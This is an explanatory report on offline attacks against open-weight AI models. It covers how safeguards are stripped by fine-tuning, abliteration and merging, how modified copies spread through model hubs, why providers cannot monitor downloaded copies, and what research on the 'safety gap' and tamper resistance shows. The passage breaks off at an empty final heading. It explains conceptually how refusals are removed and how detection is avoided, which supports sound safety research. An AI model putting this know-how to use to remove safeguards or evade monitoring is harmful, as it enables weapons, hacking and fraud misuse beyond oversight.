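# Offline attacks on open-weight AI models: why they go unseen and how modified copies spread

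## Open-weight models and how they are modified and shared

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download. Well-known open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. Anyone with the files can run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Businesses and researchers like this because they can retrain a model on their own data and usually pay less. But people can also remove whatever makes a model refuse dangerous requests. An offline attack is an attempt to defeat a model's safeguards on a downloaded copy, with no provider in between. A safety-stripped model is one whose refusals someone has deliberately removed, though the people who make these models usually call them "uncensored".

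### Weights, downloads and hosted models

A language model turns text into numbers, performs a very long series of multiplications and additions on them, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. During training, a computer has the model predict the next fragment across an enormous body of text and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The final weights are saved in a set of files. The software that does the arithmetic is small by comparison, and free versions are easy to get.

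"Open-weight" is a weaker standard than "open source". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Someone who downloads one of these models therefore can't rebuild it from scratch, but can run or change it with only the weights.

The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers. Users send and receive text through a website or app, and the provider can screen that text, close accounts and quickly change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI can't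 do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when the paper was written. The company could stop offering the files, but existing copies would still work.

Many models are available both through the provider's servers and as downloadable weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers on 23 October 2026 and promised on the Kimi tech blog to publish the weights by 4 November, which it did. Amazon sells access to its Ergo model through its cloud service and also gives the weights away. Such providers control only the use that goes through their own servers.

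### Which safeguards travel with the weights

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop harmful use, and a jailbreak is any way of getting a model to do what its safeguards were meant to prevent. The location of a safeguard matters a great deal for an open-weight model.

Some safeguards are in the weights themselves. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model further on the ratings. If raters mark down answers that help with weapons or fraud, the model learns to refuse such requests. Developers can also act earlier by removing dangerous material from the training text, so that the model has less to reveal. Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, cutting hacking data before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut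 its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

Other safeguards are outside the model. Filters are separate programs that check the user's request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. Monitoring, identity checks and account bans exist only as part of the provider's service.

The only safeguards certain to come with a downloaded model are those trained into its weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the model, but the user can choose not to run it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls such add-ons trivial to disable but still worth shipping, because they prevent accidents, stop unsophisticated misusers and give honest companies something to build into their products.

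That leaves trained-in safeguards as the main protection against a determined person, and changing the weights can remove them. Researchers use the term "tamper resistance" for how much effort it takes to remove a safeguard, or restore a withheld capability, in this way. A model trained to refuse may well still have the relevant knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusal. If the developer kept that knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data, the attacker has to teach it to the model.

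### Fine-tuning, abliteration and merging

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. It adjusts the weights in the same way as the original training, but takes much less time, and companies routinely use it to fit a model to their own documents or house style. Developers instil refusals through extra training at the end, so other people can train them away with examples in which the model complies with requests. A variant that needs less computing power leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on file that modifies their effect. People can also weaken refusals without meaning to. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning for harmless purposes brought out harmful behaviour.

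Abliteration edits the weights directly, without retraining. While a model processes a request, it represents the text so far as lists of numbers. These lists differ fairly consistently between requests the model refuses and requests it answers, so refusal corresponds roughly to a direction in the space the numbers describe. Abliteration alters the weights to suppress that direction. The model then largely stops refusing but keeps its knowledge and most of its skill. According to *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), a survey of the people who make and share such models, abliteration required a working knowledge of models' internal structure until late 2025, when an automated tool appeared that requires almost none.

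Merging combines two or more trained models into one, in the simplest case by averaging their corresponding weights. It needs no further training, but the models must share the same internal layout, which in practice usually means they derive from the same original model. 10a Labs found people merging safety-stripped models with others to improve abilities such as reasoning. The merged models get their lack of refusals from the safety-stripped ones.

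Whatever the method, the modified weights run in the same software as the original. How much harm the modification adds depends on what the model could already do. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. A weak model has a small safety gap even if it no longer refuses anything, because it has little dangerous capability.

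### Size, precision and hardware

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold its weights in memory. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so 8 billion weights take 16 gigabytes (GB). Quantization lowers the precision of the weights by rounding each one to one of a smaller set of values, which takes fewer bits to store. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes about 4 GB and fits in an ordinary laptop's memory, while one with 750 billion takes about 375 GB and needs a server with several specialised chips.

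| Number of weights | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 24 billion | 48 GB | 24 GB | 12 GB |
| 750 billion | 1,500 GB | 750 GB | 375 GB |
| 1.1 trillion | 2,200 GB | 1,100 GB | 550 GB |

Real files are somewhat bigger. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, and TrustList's *Ergo launch* gives its download sizes as 2.22 terabytes at 16 bits, 1.17 terabytes at 8 bits and 626 GB at 4 bits. The 4-bit download is 14 per cent larger than 1.1 trillion weights would be at exactly 4 bits each. Some excess is expected because low-precision formats also store scaling factors for each small block of weights, and developers often leave sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A running model needs more memory to hold the conversation. Rounding also reduces quality somewhat, though at 4 bits the loss is usually small enough that hobbyists accept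 it.

Ergo uses only 55 billion of its weights for each fragment of text, which saves computation. This doesn't save much memory, because the next fragment may use different weights, so all of them have to be available.

This arithmetic largely explains which models people modify. Models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the range that best suits laptops and home graphics cards, made up 41 per cent of the entries in the 10a Labs survey.

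### From upload to application

An open-weight model is usually first released on a model hub, a website or registry where people upload and download models. The best known is Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker (2026) mentions its purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. Moonshot published the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights there, as TechNode reported in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Once a model is on a hub, anyone can download the files, change them and upload the result under another name.

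10a Labs traced one such chain from end to end. It began with Mistral Small, a 24-billion-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. A commercial AI service wanted a version that would not refuse requests, and commissioned one from an established maker of safety-stripped models, who combined fine-tuning with a direct edit like those used in abliteration. The service reported that the finished model refused 2.2 per cent of requests on its test. Researchers more often report the compliance rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers. The 2.2 per cent figure comes from the seller and depends on what the test asked.

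Volunteers who had no part in the modification then converted the model into formats for different kinds of hardware, mostly at lower precision, and uploaded it again. Hugging Face eventually held 73 of these repackaged copies. At 4 bits the model needs about 12 GB, so it can run on a good home computer. Nobody seems to have organised this work. The people who modify models and those who repackage them are mostly different, and some repackagers take requests from the public.

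10a Labs found 77 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, that used either the modified model or the service's paid connection to its models. They included chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of a chatbot made for criminals. Because the count combines both kinds of use, fewer than 77 must have run the modified model on their own machines, perhaps far fewer.

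Application builders often get their models from a registry such as Ollama, which fetches a model and starts it with a single command. Of the surveyed applications that work with safety-stripped models, 43 per cent had instructions that mentioned Ollama and 14 per cent had instructions that mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Few application builders will use a publicly uploaded model that nobody has compressed or put in a registry.

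It is hard to determine who is responsible for a modified model when so many people and companies, often in different countries, have handled it. Mistral AI published a model with its safeguards in place, the maker of the modified version removed them on commission, and the repackagers only changed the format.

### How far open-weight models trail the best hosted ones

The leading open-weight model trails hosted models by about three months, according to the most direct recent measure. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) scored each open-weight model on an index that combines many tests, then found when a publicly available hosted model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177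 days behind. The leading hosted model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes better weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind when Raschka counted 29 days later. The lag at release has not shrunk steadily. It was 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, then 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Mozilla cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which uses a different index.

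Open-weight models compare much better with hosted models on some kinds of work than on others, which a combined score doesn't show. In the comparison Amazon (2026) published when it launched Ergo, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public programming test, and beat every hosted model in the table, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the best open-weight score was Ergo's 20.5, against 72.6 for Fable 5.2. A company's in-house test deserves some suspicion, but this one favors Amazon's hosted competitors. Mantell and Stewart (2026) similarly report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch's researchers gave six models eleven tasks from their own office, the open-weight ones struggled even where the task was well defined.

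For misuse, a model's hacking ability matters more than its average ability. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the leading hosted models of six to seven months earlier at hacking. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores behind this comparison rest on only a few tests. The comparison also dates from October, before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights were released.

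Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. Moonshot AI and Z.ai are at the top, and Alibaba and DeepSeek are also prominent. The main American developers are Amazon, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, and the leading European one is Mistral AI. The three-month lag applies only to these companies' largest models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, belongs to a class of models with about 3 trillion weights, which at 4 bits per weight would need about 1,500 GB of memory, far more than any home computer has. The safety-stripped models that people run on laptops are hundreds of times smaller and a good deal less capable.

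## Why attempts on a downloaded model go unseen

A provider that hosts a model automatically receives a record of each attempt at misuse, including failed ones. A downloaded copy sends the developer nothing, because the software can run without a network connection. If a version of the software did report back, the user could disconnect the machine or switch to another version.

An offline attacker therefore doesn't need to be good at hiding. How much the developer loses by having no record of the attempts depends on what it could have done with one.

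### What the provider of a hosted model can do

For example, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has described its safeguards in detail. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the measures against people seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fastest of these measures are classifiers, AI models that filter requests and answers as they pass. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent.

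More powerful classifiers review the conversations afterwards. Anthropic calls this "offline monitoring", but it means reading the logs of a hosted model and is unrelated to offline attacks. Because these classifiers don't have to work in real time, they can catch jailbreaks that the faster ones miss. People also do some of the reviewing, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*.

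Some attacks show up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work. Any single variation may look like a harmless oddity. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic therefore began keeping the prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, even for business customers whose data it had previously not kept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that attackers may also spread a campaign over several sessions and accounts, or work through access keys stolen from legitimate customers. A stolen key is hard to spot unless the provider can see that someone has started using it unusually.

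The provider can then act against the user. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and reversed 42,000 of those bans after 398,000 appeals. The total covers every kind of violation, including use from countries the company doesn't serve, so it can't be used to estimate how many people attempted jailbreaks. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and had enough detail on each to match the user's methods against a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. Nobody could compile comparable records on people who attack downloaded models.

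Finally, the provider can change the model or the filters around it. Anthropic's 2025 report says that adjusting the classifiers to stop a new jailbreak often takes one to ten days, while fixing a deeper flaw may take weeks or months. On 12 June 2026, the US government put export controls on Claude Fable 5 after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everybody. By the time it restored access on 1 July, it had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

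### What ends at download

Most of these measures depend on the provider running the model, so they end or weaken once people can download it.

| With a hosted model, the provider can | After download |
|---|---|
| screen requests and answers | the user can leave the filter out |
| store conversations and review them later | the developer receives no conversations |
| link attempts across sessions and accounts | the user needs no account to run the model |
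| ban a user | a model hub can close an account, but the user keeps the files |
| fix a weakness for everyone at once | a fix reaches only people who choose to install it |
| withdraw the model | existing copies go on working |
| watch forums for new jailbreaks | the developer can still watch, but can't repair existing copies |

Z.ai, the open-weight developer that makes the GLM models, has conceded most of this in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety.

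Tse and colleagues accept that once a model's weights are released, developers can't monitor how people use them, detect patterns of abuse or trace a particular misuse to its source. They also point out that a fix works only if the people running the model adopt it. Someone who wants to exploit the weakness has good reason to keep the old version.

A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all users and restored it, with changes, within three weeks. If the weights had been public, the export controls would have come too late for any copies people had already made.

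Anthropic has drafted a severity scale, from zero to four, for jailbreaks that help with hacking. A jailbreak can score higher if no near-term fix exists, which is normally the case for any successful attack on a downloaded copy of a model.

The developer also cannot learn from an offline attack it never hears about, and may well release its next model with the same weakness. By contrast, when Anthropic stops a misuse campaign, it uses what it found to strengthen its safeguards.

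### What the attacker gains

The attacker can try as often as the hardware allows. No one counts the failed attempts, and each extra attempt uses a little electricity and time.

A downloaded model also stays the same, so an attacker can study it for months, and whatever works on it keeps working. On a hosted model, an approach that partly worked yesterday may fail today, without the attacker knowing whether the provider changed something or the approach was never any good.

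Access to the model's internals probably matters most. From outside, an attacker sees only the text of a refusal. With the weights, the attacker can see how probable the refusal was and calculate which changes to the prompt would make it less likely, instead of guessing. The attacker can also change the weights themselves, and researchers have measured what this costs. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can therefore only hope to make the process burdensome.

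For comparison, Anthropic ran a public challenge to get a hosted model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50, even though an automatic grader told them how good each answer was, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Anthropic cautions that the hours don't carry over directly to its products because it later deployed different classifiers. Still, a provider watching for misuse would have had dozens of hours of suspicious conversation to notice.

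An attacker on a downloaded model also keeps the purpose of the work private. In Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*,

 the argument is that logs deterred hackers even when bans didn't, because a provider that discovered them later could read off their methods, goals and targets. A capable open-weight model removes that cost. Saxe reckons that eight data-centre chips "in a warehouse somewhere" are enough to run GLM-5.2 privately, and expects compressed versions to need less. The hardware estimate is easier to accept than the claim about deterrence, for which the essay offers no measurements.

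### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much difference detection can make. Suppose an attacker tries one prompt after another on a hosted model. Each attempt has a chance *s* of producing the harmful answer and a chance *p* of leading the provider to detect the attacker and close the account. Neither happens with chance (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), and then the attacker tries again. The run ends at the first attempt on which something does happen. On any given attempt the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*), which multiplies out to *s* + *p* − *sp*. The chance that success comes no later than detection is therefore

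*s* / (*s* + *p* − *sp*).

"No later than" means that an attempt which works and gives the attacker away at the same moment counts as a success.

If *s* is 0.1 per cent and *p* is 1 per cent, the formula gives 0.001 / 0.01099, or about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the real ones surely vary a great deal between models and attackers. If the attacker uses ten new accounts and the provider fails to connect them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.909¹⁰, or about 61 per cent. Offline, *p* is zero and the formula gives 1, so the attacker eventually succeeds. How long that takes depends on *s*, since the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

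| Situation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Hosted, one account | 9% |
| Hosted, ten accounts the provider doesn't connect | 61% |
| Hosted, ten accounts the provider closes together at the first detection | 9% |
| Offline, 1,000 attempts | 63% |
| Offline, 5,000 attempts | 99% |

Detection limits how many attempts an attacker can make, without making any single attempt less likely to work. In this example, an account lasts 91 attempts on average. If the provider can't link accounts that belong to the same attacker, detection only adds the price of a new account every 91 attempts, and an attacker with fifty accounts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. At one attempt a minute, the 5,000 offline attempts would take three and a half days.

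The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that the chances stay constant. In practice attackers learn from their failures, so *s* rises. On a hosted model *p* should rise as well, because a long run of similar prompts is itself suspicious, but offline *p* stays the same.

It also assumes that a successful attack exists. If no prompt gets through, *s* is zero and repeated attempts don't help. That may be close to the truth for some requests to a well-defended hosted model. The assumption that an attack exists is much safer for a downloaded copy, whose owner isn't limited to prompts, though the copy may still lack the capability the attacker wants.

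The example overstates the provider's effectiveness in one respect, because it assumes that detection stops the attacker at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a review of operations the company had disrupted, describes a criminal group that used a stolen key for roughly three weeks to attack further organisations.

In another respect, this calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a single harmful answer is seldom enough. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each of 50 further questions carries the same 1 per cent risk of detection, the attacker has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through all of them. The chance of finding the jailbreak unnoticed is 9 per cent, but the chance of also finishing the project unnoticed is only between 5 and 6 per cent. An attacker working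 offline runs no such risk with the further questions.

Patching further widens the gap between attacking a hosted model and attacking a downloaded one. A jailbreak on a hosted model works only until the provider finds and blocks it, so a project of several months may need several jailbreaks, each requiring its own risky attempts. Sharing a jailbreak gets it blocked sooner, because Anthropic pays outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks and offers rewards of up to $26,000 to people who report one. A modified copy of a downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone has the file, however widely it is shared. Tse and colleagues note that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people who could not have done it themselves.

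### How far "undetectable" is the right word

Although the developer can't see the attempt, other people can sometimes see something before or after it.

A model hub can record which account or network address downloaded which files, but the record doesn't show what people do with them afterward. Almost everyone who downloads a popular model has an ordinary reason, and an attacker's download of gpt-oss-120b looks like the millions of others each month. People can also pass the files on without using the hub.

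Many users of the largest models rent the hardware. The rental company knows who is paying and how long the chips run, but it would not ordinarily inspect what a customer computes on them. Tse and colleagues argue that this kind of misuse is mainly limited to well-resourced groups, because serving and retraining the biggest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise. This barrier gives some protection against misuse of the largest models, but none against misuse of the laptop-sized models that people modify most.

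Some companies run open-weight models for paying customers and can log and filter their prompts much as Anthropic does, if they choose to. A reader's comment under Saxe's essay suggests that this monitoring makes outside hosts risky for attackers. Saxe expects criminals to set up their own hosts and sell each other access, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. Only the operator of such a service would see a customer's prompts, and the operator would be unlikely to intervene.

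Modified models are most visible when someone uploads them. A person who publishes one usually says what it is, because they want others to find it, and a hub can then take it down. Unlabeled or mislabeled models are harder to identify. Casper and colleagues describe methods that infer from the weights alone which model another descends from, but charting a whole hub this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons, and the methods don't yet handle merged models. Developers can also hide an identifying mark, or watermark, in a model, but ordinary changes such as quantization, fine-tuning and merging can make current watermarks undetectable. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list better tools for tracing harmful models to their origin among research priorities agreed by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They also want societies to prepare for misuse, because they don't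 think prevention alone is reliable once weights are public.

Applications leave traces only when their builders publish the code. 10a Labs connected 77 such applications to one commercial service and its modified model.

The remaining evidence is the harm itself. Victims report fraud, security firms recover malicious code and police find illegal images, and investigators can sometimes work out what kind of model was involved. Casper and colleagues cite findings that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Often, though, investigators can't identify the tool from the harm. A fraudulent email, for example, reads the same whichever model wrote it. A hosted provider can mark everything its model produces, but a person running a model locally can turn off or remove those marks, as Tse and colleagues explain.

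Tse and colleagues also suggest that developers look for indirect evidence in how people abuse comparable hosted models, on the assumption that offline users want similar things. Companies such as Moonshot can do this more easily because they sell access to the same models they give away. This might show what kinds of misuse to expect, but the logs are least likely to include people who are determined to avoid being logged.

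An attack on a downloaded model can accurately be called "undetectable" if the attacker runs it on their own hardware, keeps the result private and uses it in ways that don't reveal it. Even then, the attacker may have left a download record. Other attacks are better described as "unseen by the developer". No one knows how many attackers meet all three conditions, and the number who make their results public can't be used to work it out.

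### Hosted models are jailbroken too

Hosted models may be less safe than this comparison suggests. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Its review of operations disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 includes a suspected Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. The group used Claude to help break into organisations and to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. If logging deterred attackers as strongly as Saxe supposes, a spy service would be among the least likely to use a hosted model.

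Providers also don't see everything that happens on their own servers. Some large customers have had access to Fable 5 without Anthropic keeping their data. Under an arrangement the company is introducing for these customers, automated systems still look for misuse, but the customers receive the warnings and can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Tse and colleagues add that customers can sometimes use providers' fine-tuning services to override a hosted model's safeguards, and call the contrast with open weights "less clean in practice".

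These points narrow the difference between hosted and downloaded models but don't remove it. The espionage case is public because Anthropic had the records. Anthropic could reconstruct the group's targets and methods, cut off its access and share what it knew with the authorities. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, investigators would have had only what they could recover from the victims. The published cases can't show what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because the review doesn't include the cases it missed.

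When Anthropic examined the Fable 5 bypass, it found that every other model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight family, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 therefore withheld little from an attacker willing to use another model. Watching a hosted model closely is most useful for abilities that no downloadable model has yet, and that advantage is temporary. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading hosted ones at hacking, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

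Attacks that people find on a downloaded model can sometimes work on hosted models too, especially similar ones. But the attacker must also get past the hosted model's filters and log review, and has no copy of those to practise on. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic knew of no jailbreak, from any source, that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour in Fable 5.

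## Experiments that remove safeguards from open-weight models

Researchers can't watch other people's offline attacks, but they can carry out their own and publish the results. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish fine-tuned Meta's chat model on a single graphics chip for less than $200. The modified model refused about 1 per cent of the harmful requests in two test sets and did about as well as before on general tests. The same year, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues undid the refusals of a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, using ten examples and less than 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

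These studies showed that refusals are easy to remove, but not why. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They compared the internal activity of 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests, and found that refusal depended largely on one direction in that activity. The models mostly stopped refusing when the direction was erased and refused even harmless requests when it was added, which suggests that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Abliteration is based on this finding.

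By 2025 hardly anyone doubted that refusals could be removed. The more useful question was what kind of model remained afterwards.

### Compliance, capability and harm

Compliance, capability and harm are separate outcomes. Compliance means only that the model answers, and a model that answers every question about nerve agents may get all the answers wrong. Compliance is the easiest outcome to measure. Researchers send the model hundreds of harmful requests and usually have another AI model judge the replies. Capability means that the answers are correct, or that a program the model wrote actually breaks into a system. Harm means that somebody loses money, health or life because of the model. Harm also depends on the attacker's skill and materials, what the attacker could have found without the model, and whether anyone intervenes.

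Fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests can also make it much less capable. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to give the most harmful-looking answers, regardless of side effects. Its accuracy on a difficult general exam fell from 59 to 18 per cent, so although it would agree to help with almost anything, its help was probably not very useful.

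Experiments that remove safeguards can test the same model before and after modification, whereas Sokhansanj's 2025 compliance tests used 20 models that other people had already modified. None of the removal experiments described here measured harm. To do that, researchers would need to compare what people achieve with and without a modified model, or find evidence in real attacks, where people dispute how much the model contributed.

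### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured compliance and capability separately, then combined the two measures. They used five Llama-3 models with 1 to 405 billion weights and five Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They removed safeguards in two ways: by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and by abliteration.

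To measure compliance, the researchers had an AI model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. To measure capability, they used a public exam of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless topics. Models rarely refuse such questions. When one did, the researchers could still measure its capability by looking up which of the four answers it had rated most probable.

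The original Llama models typically answered fewer than 5 per cent of the harmful biology questions. With their safeguards removed, they answered up to 95 per cent, and their exam accuracy hardly changed. Meta's safety training had evidently suppressed the answers without removing the underlying knowledge.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiply exam accuracy by compliance to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". If *a* is accuracy and *c* is compliance, the safety gap is

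(*a* × *c*) after removal − (*a* × *c*) before removal.

Accuracy in biology rose from about 55 per cent for the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent for the largest. If we assume for simplicity that both models comply with 5 per cent of harmful requests before their safeguards are removed and 95 per cent afterwards, the safety gap is about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest, with the increase due entirely to the larger model's higher accuracy.

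Tests on the safeguarded models would reveal almost none of this. Most of the original Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, because they refused nearly everything. One 70-billion-weight model was an exception, having complied unusually often even before its safeguards were removed.

The formula overstates dangerous capability because it counts correct guesses. With four options per question, a model that guessed at random would get about 25 per cent right, and at 95 per cent compliance its dangerous capability would be 0.24. Correcting for guesses lowers the smallest model's accuracy from 55 to 40 per cent and the largest model's from 85 to 80. This makes the trend with model size steeper, since the largest model then scores twice as high as the smallest instead of about one and a half times as high.

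More seriously, choosing the right option is much easier than guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate will be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless exam. They studied only two families of models. They could not abliterate the 405-billion-weight model on their hardware, so its result comes from fine-tuning alone.

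Removing safeguards by fine-tuning made the models' answers worse, but abliteration made almost no difference to quality. On 100 trivia questions, an AI judge typically rated the fine-tuned models' answers 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Scores on the multiple-choice exam didn't reflect this damage, so a study that relies on such an exam alone may make a modified model look more useful than it is.

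### Worst-case testing before release

Dombrowski and colleagues complained that developers seemed to test only the safeguarded versions of their models. Meta had published no figures from its weapons testing, Alibaba had apparently not tried to remove the safeguards in its safety tests, and DeepSeek had reported no safety tests at all.

A month later, OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe trying to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They trained the model to stop refusing and then trained it further in biology and hacking. The biology training used tasks related to creating threats and gave the model access to a web browser. The hacking training used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. This test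 covers much more than the safety gap, because it includes abilities an attacker could add to the model as well as abilities that its refusals had blocked.

The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" risk level in both fields under its own safety framework. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly more capable in biology, but it did not go substantially beyond what people could already download. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

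OpenAI has more computing power and expertise than nearly any attacker, so the result is a reasonable upper estimate for August 2025. It is less reliable for later years, since attackers can apply better methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist. I would also be wary of deciding whether to release a model by comparing it with other open-weight models. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass that test while the total danger keeps growing.

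### Twenty-one small models

Hossain and colleagues made the broadest comparison, trying nine kinds of tampering on 21 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights. The University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Dombrowski and colleagues work, led the team. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings, about 7,500 in all, and kept the most harmful result. They rejected any result in which the model's score on the general exam fell by more than a tenth, which rules out wrecked models like the Qwen3-8B described above.

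They graded answers from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Among ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90.

The scale mixes willingness with quality, so a score of 0.86 doesn't mean that the model complied with 86 per cent of requests. The chat versions of Llama 3 generally scored higher after tampering than the raw versions, which Meta had not yet trained to hold a conversation. The chat versions wrote better answers but didn't refuse less often. For a similar reason, a low score before tampering doesn't prove that a model has a safeguard. The raw version of a Mistral model scored 0.31 and the chat version 0.64, probably because the raw version was bad at following instructions of any kind.

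Results also depend on the choice of test questions. Hossain and colleagues compared their scores with those from three other safety tests and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.71. Scores tended to rise and fall together across the tests, but two tests could easily rank the same pair of models differently.

Harmless fine-tuning also weakened safeguards. For the chat version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, the average score was 0.35 after harmless training and 0.85 after malicious training. The researchers again kept the worst of 40 trials, so a company that fine-tunes a model once on its own documents should usually expect less damage. But an attacker with a downloaded copy can run 40 trials unseen and keep the worst result.

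The University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls the study's 21 models "leading". "Popular" would be fairer, since people run models of this size on laptops. Five of the 21 are versions of a single Llama model to which other researchers had added defences. The press release also mentions disinformation campaigns, email scams and hazardous chemicals, but the study didn't test whether a modified model makes any of these easier.

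Hossain and colleagues tried a few attacks on two larger models. After fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.93, each higher than the 8-billion-weight model in its family. Size alone evidently gives no protection in that range. The leading open-weight models are more than ten times larger than these, and attacking them takes much more hardware.

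### GLM-5.3 and other large models

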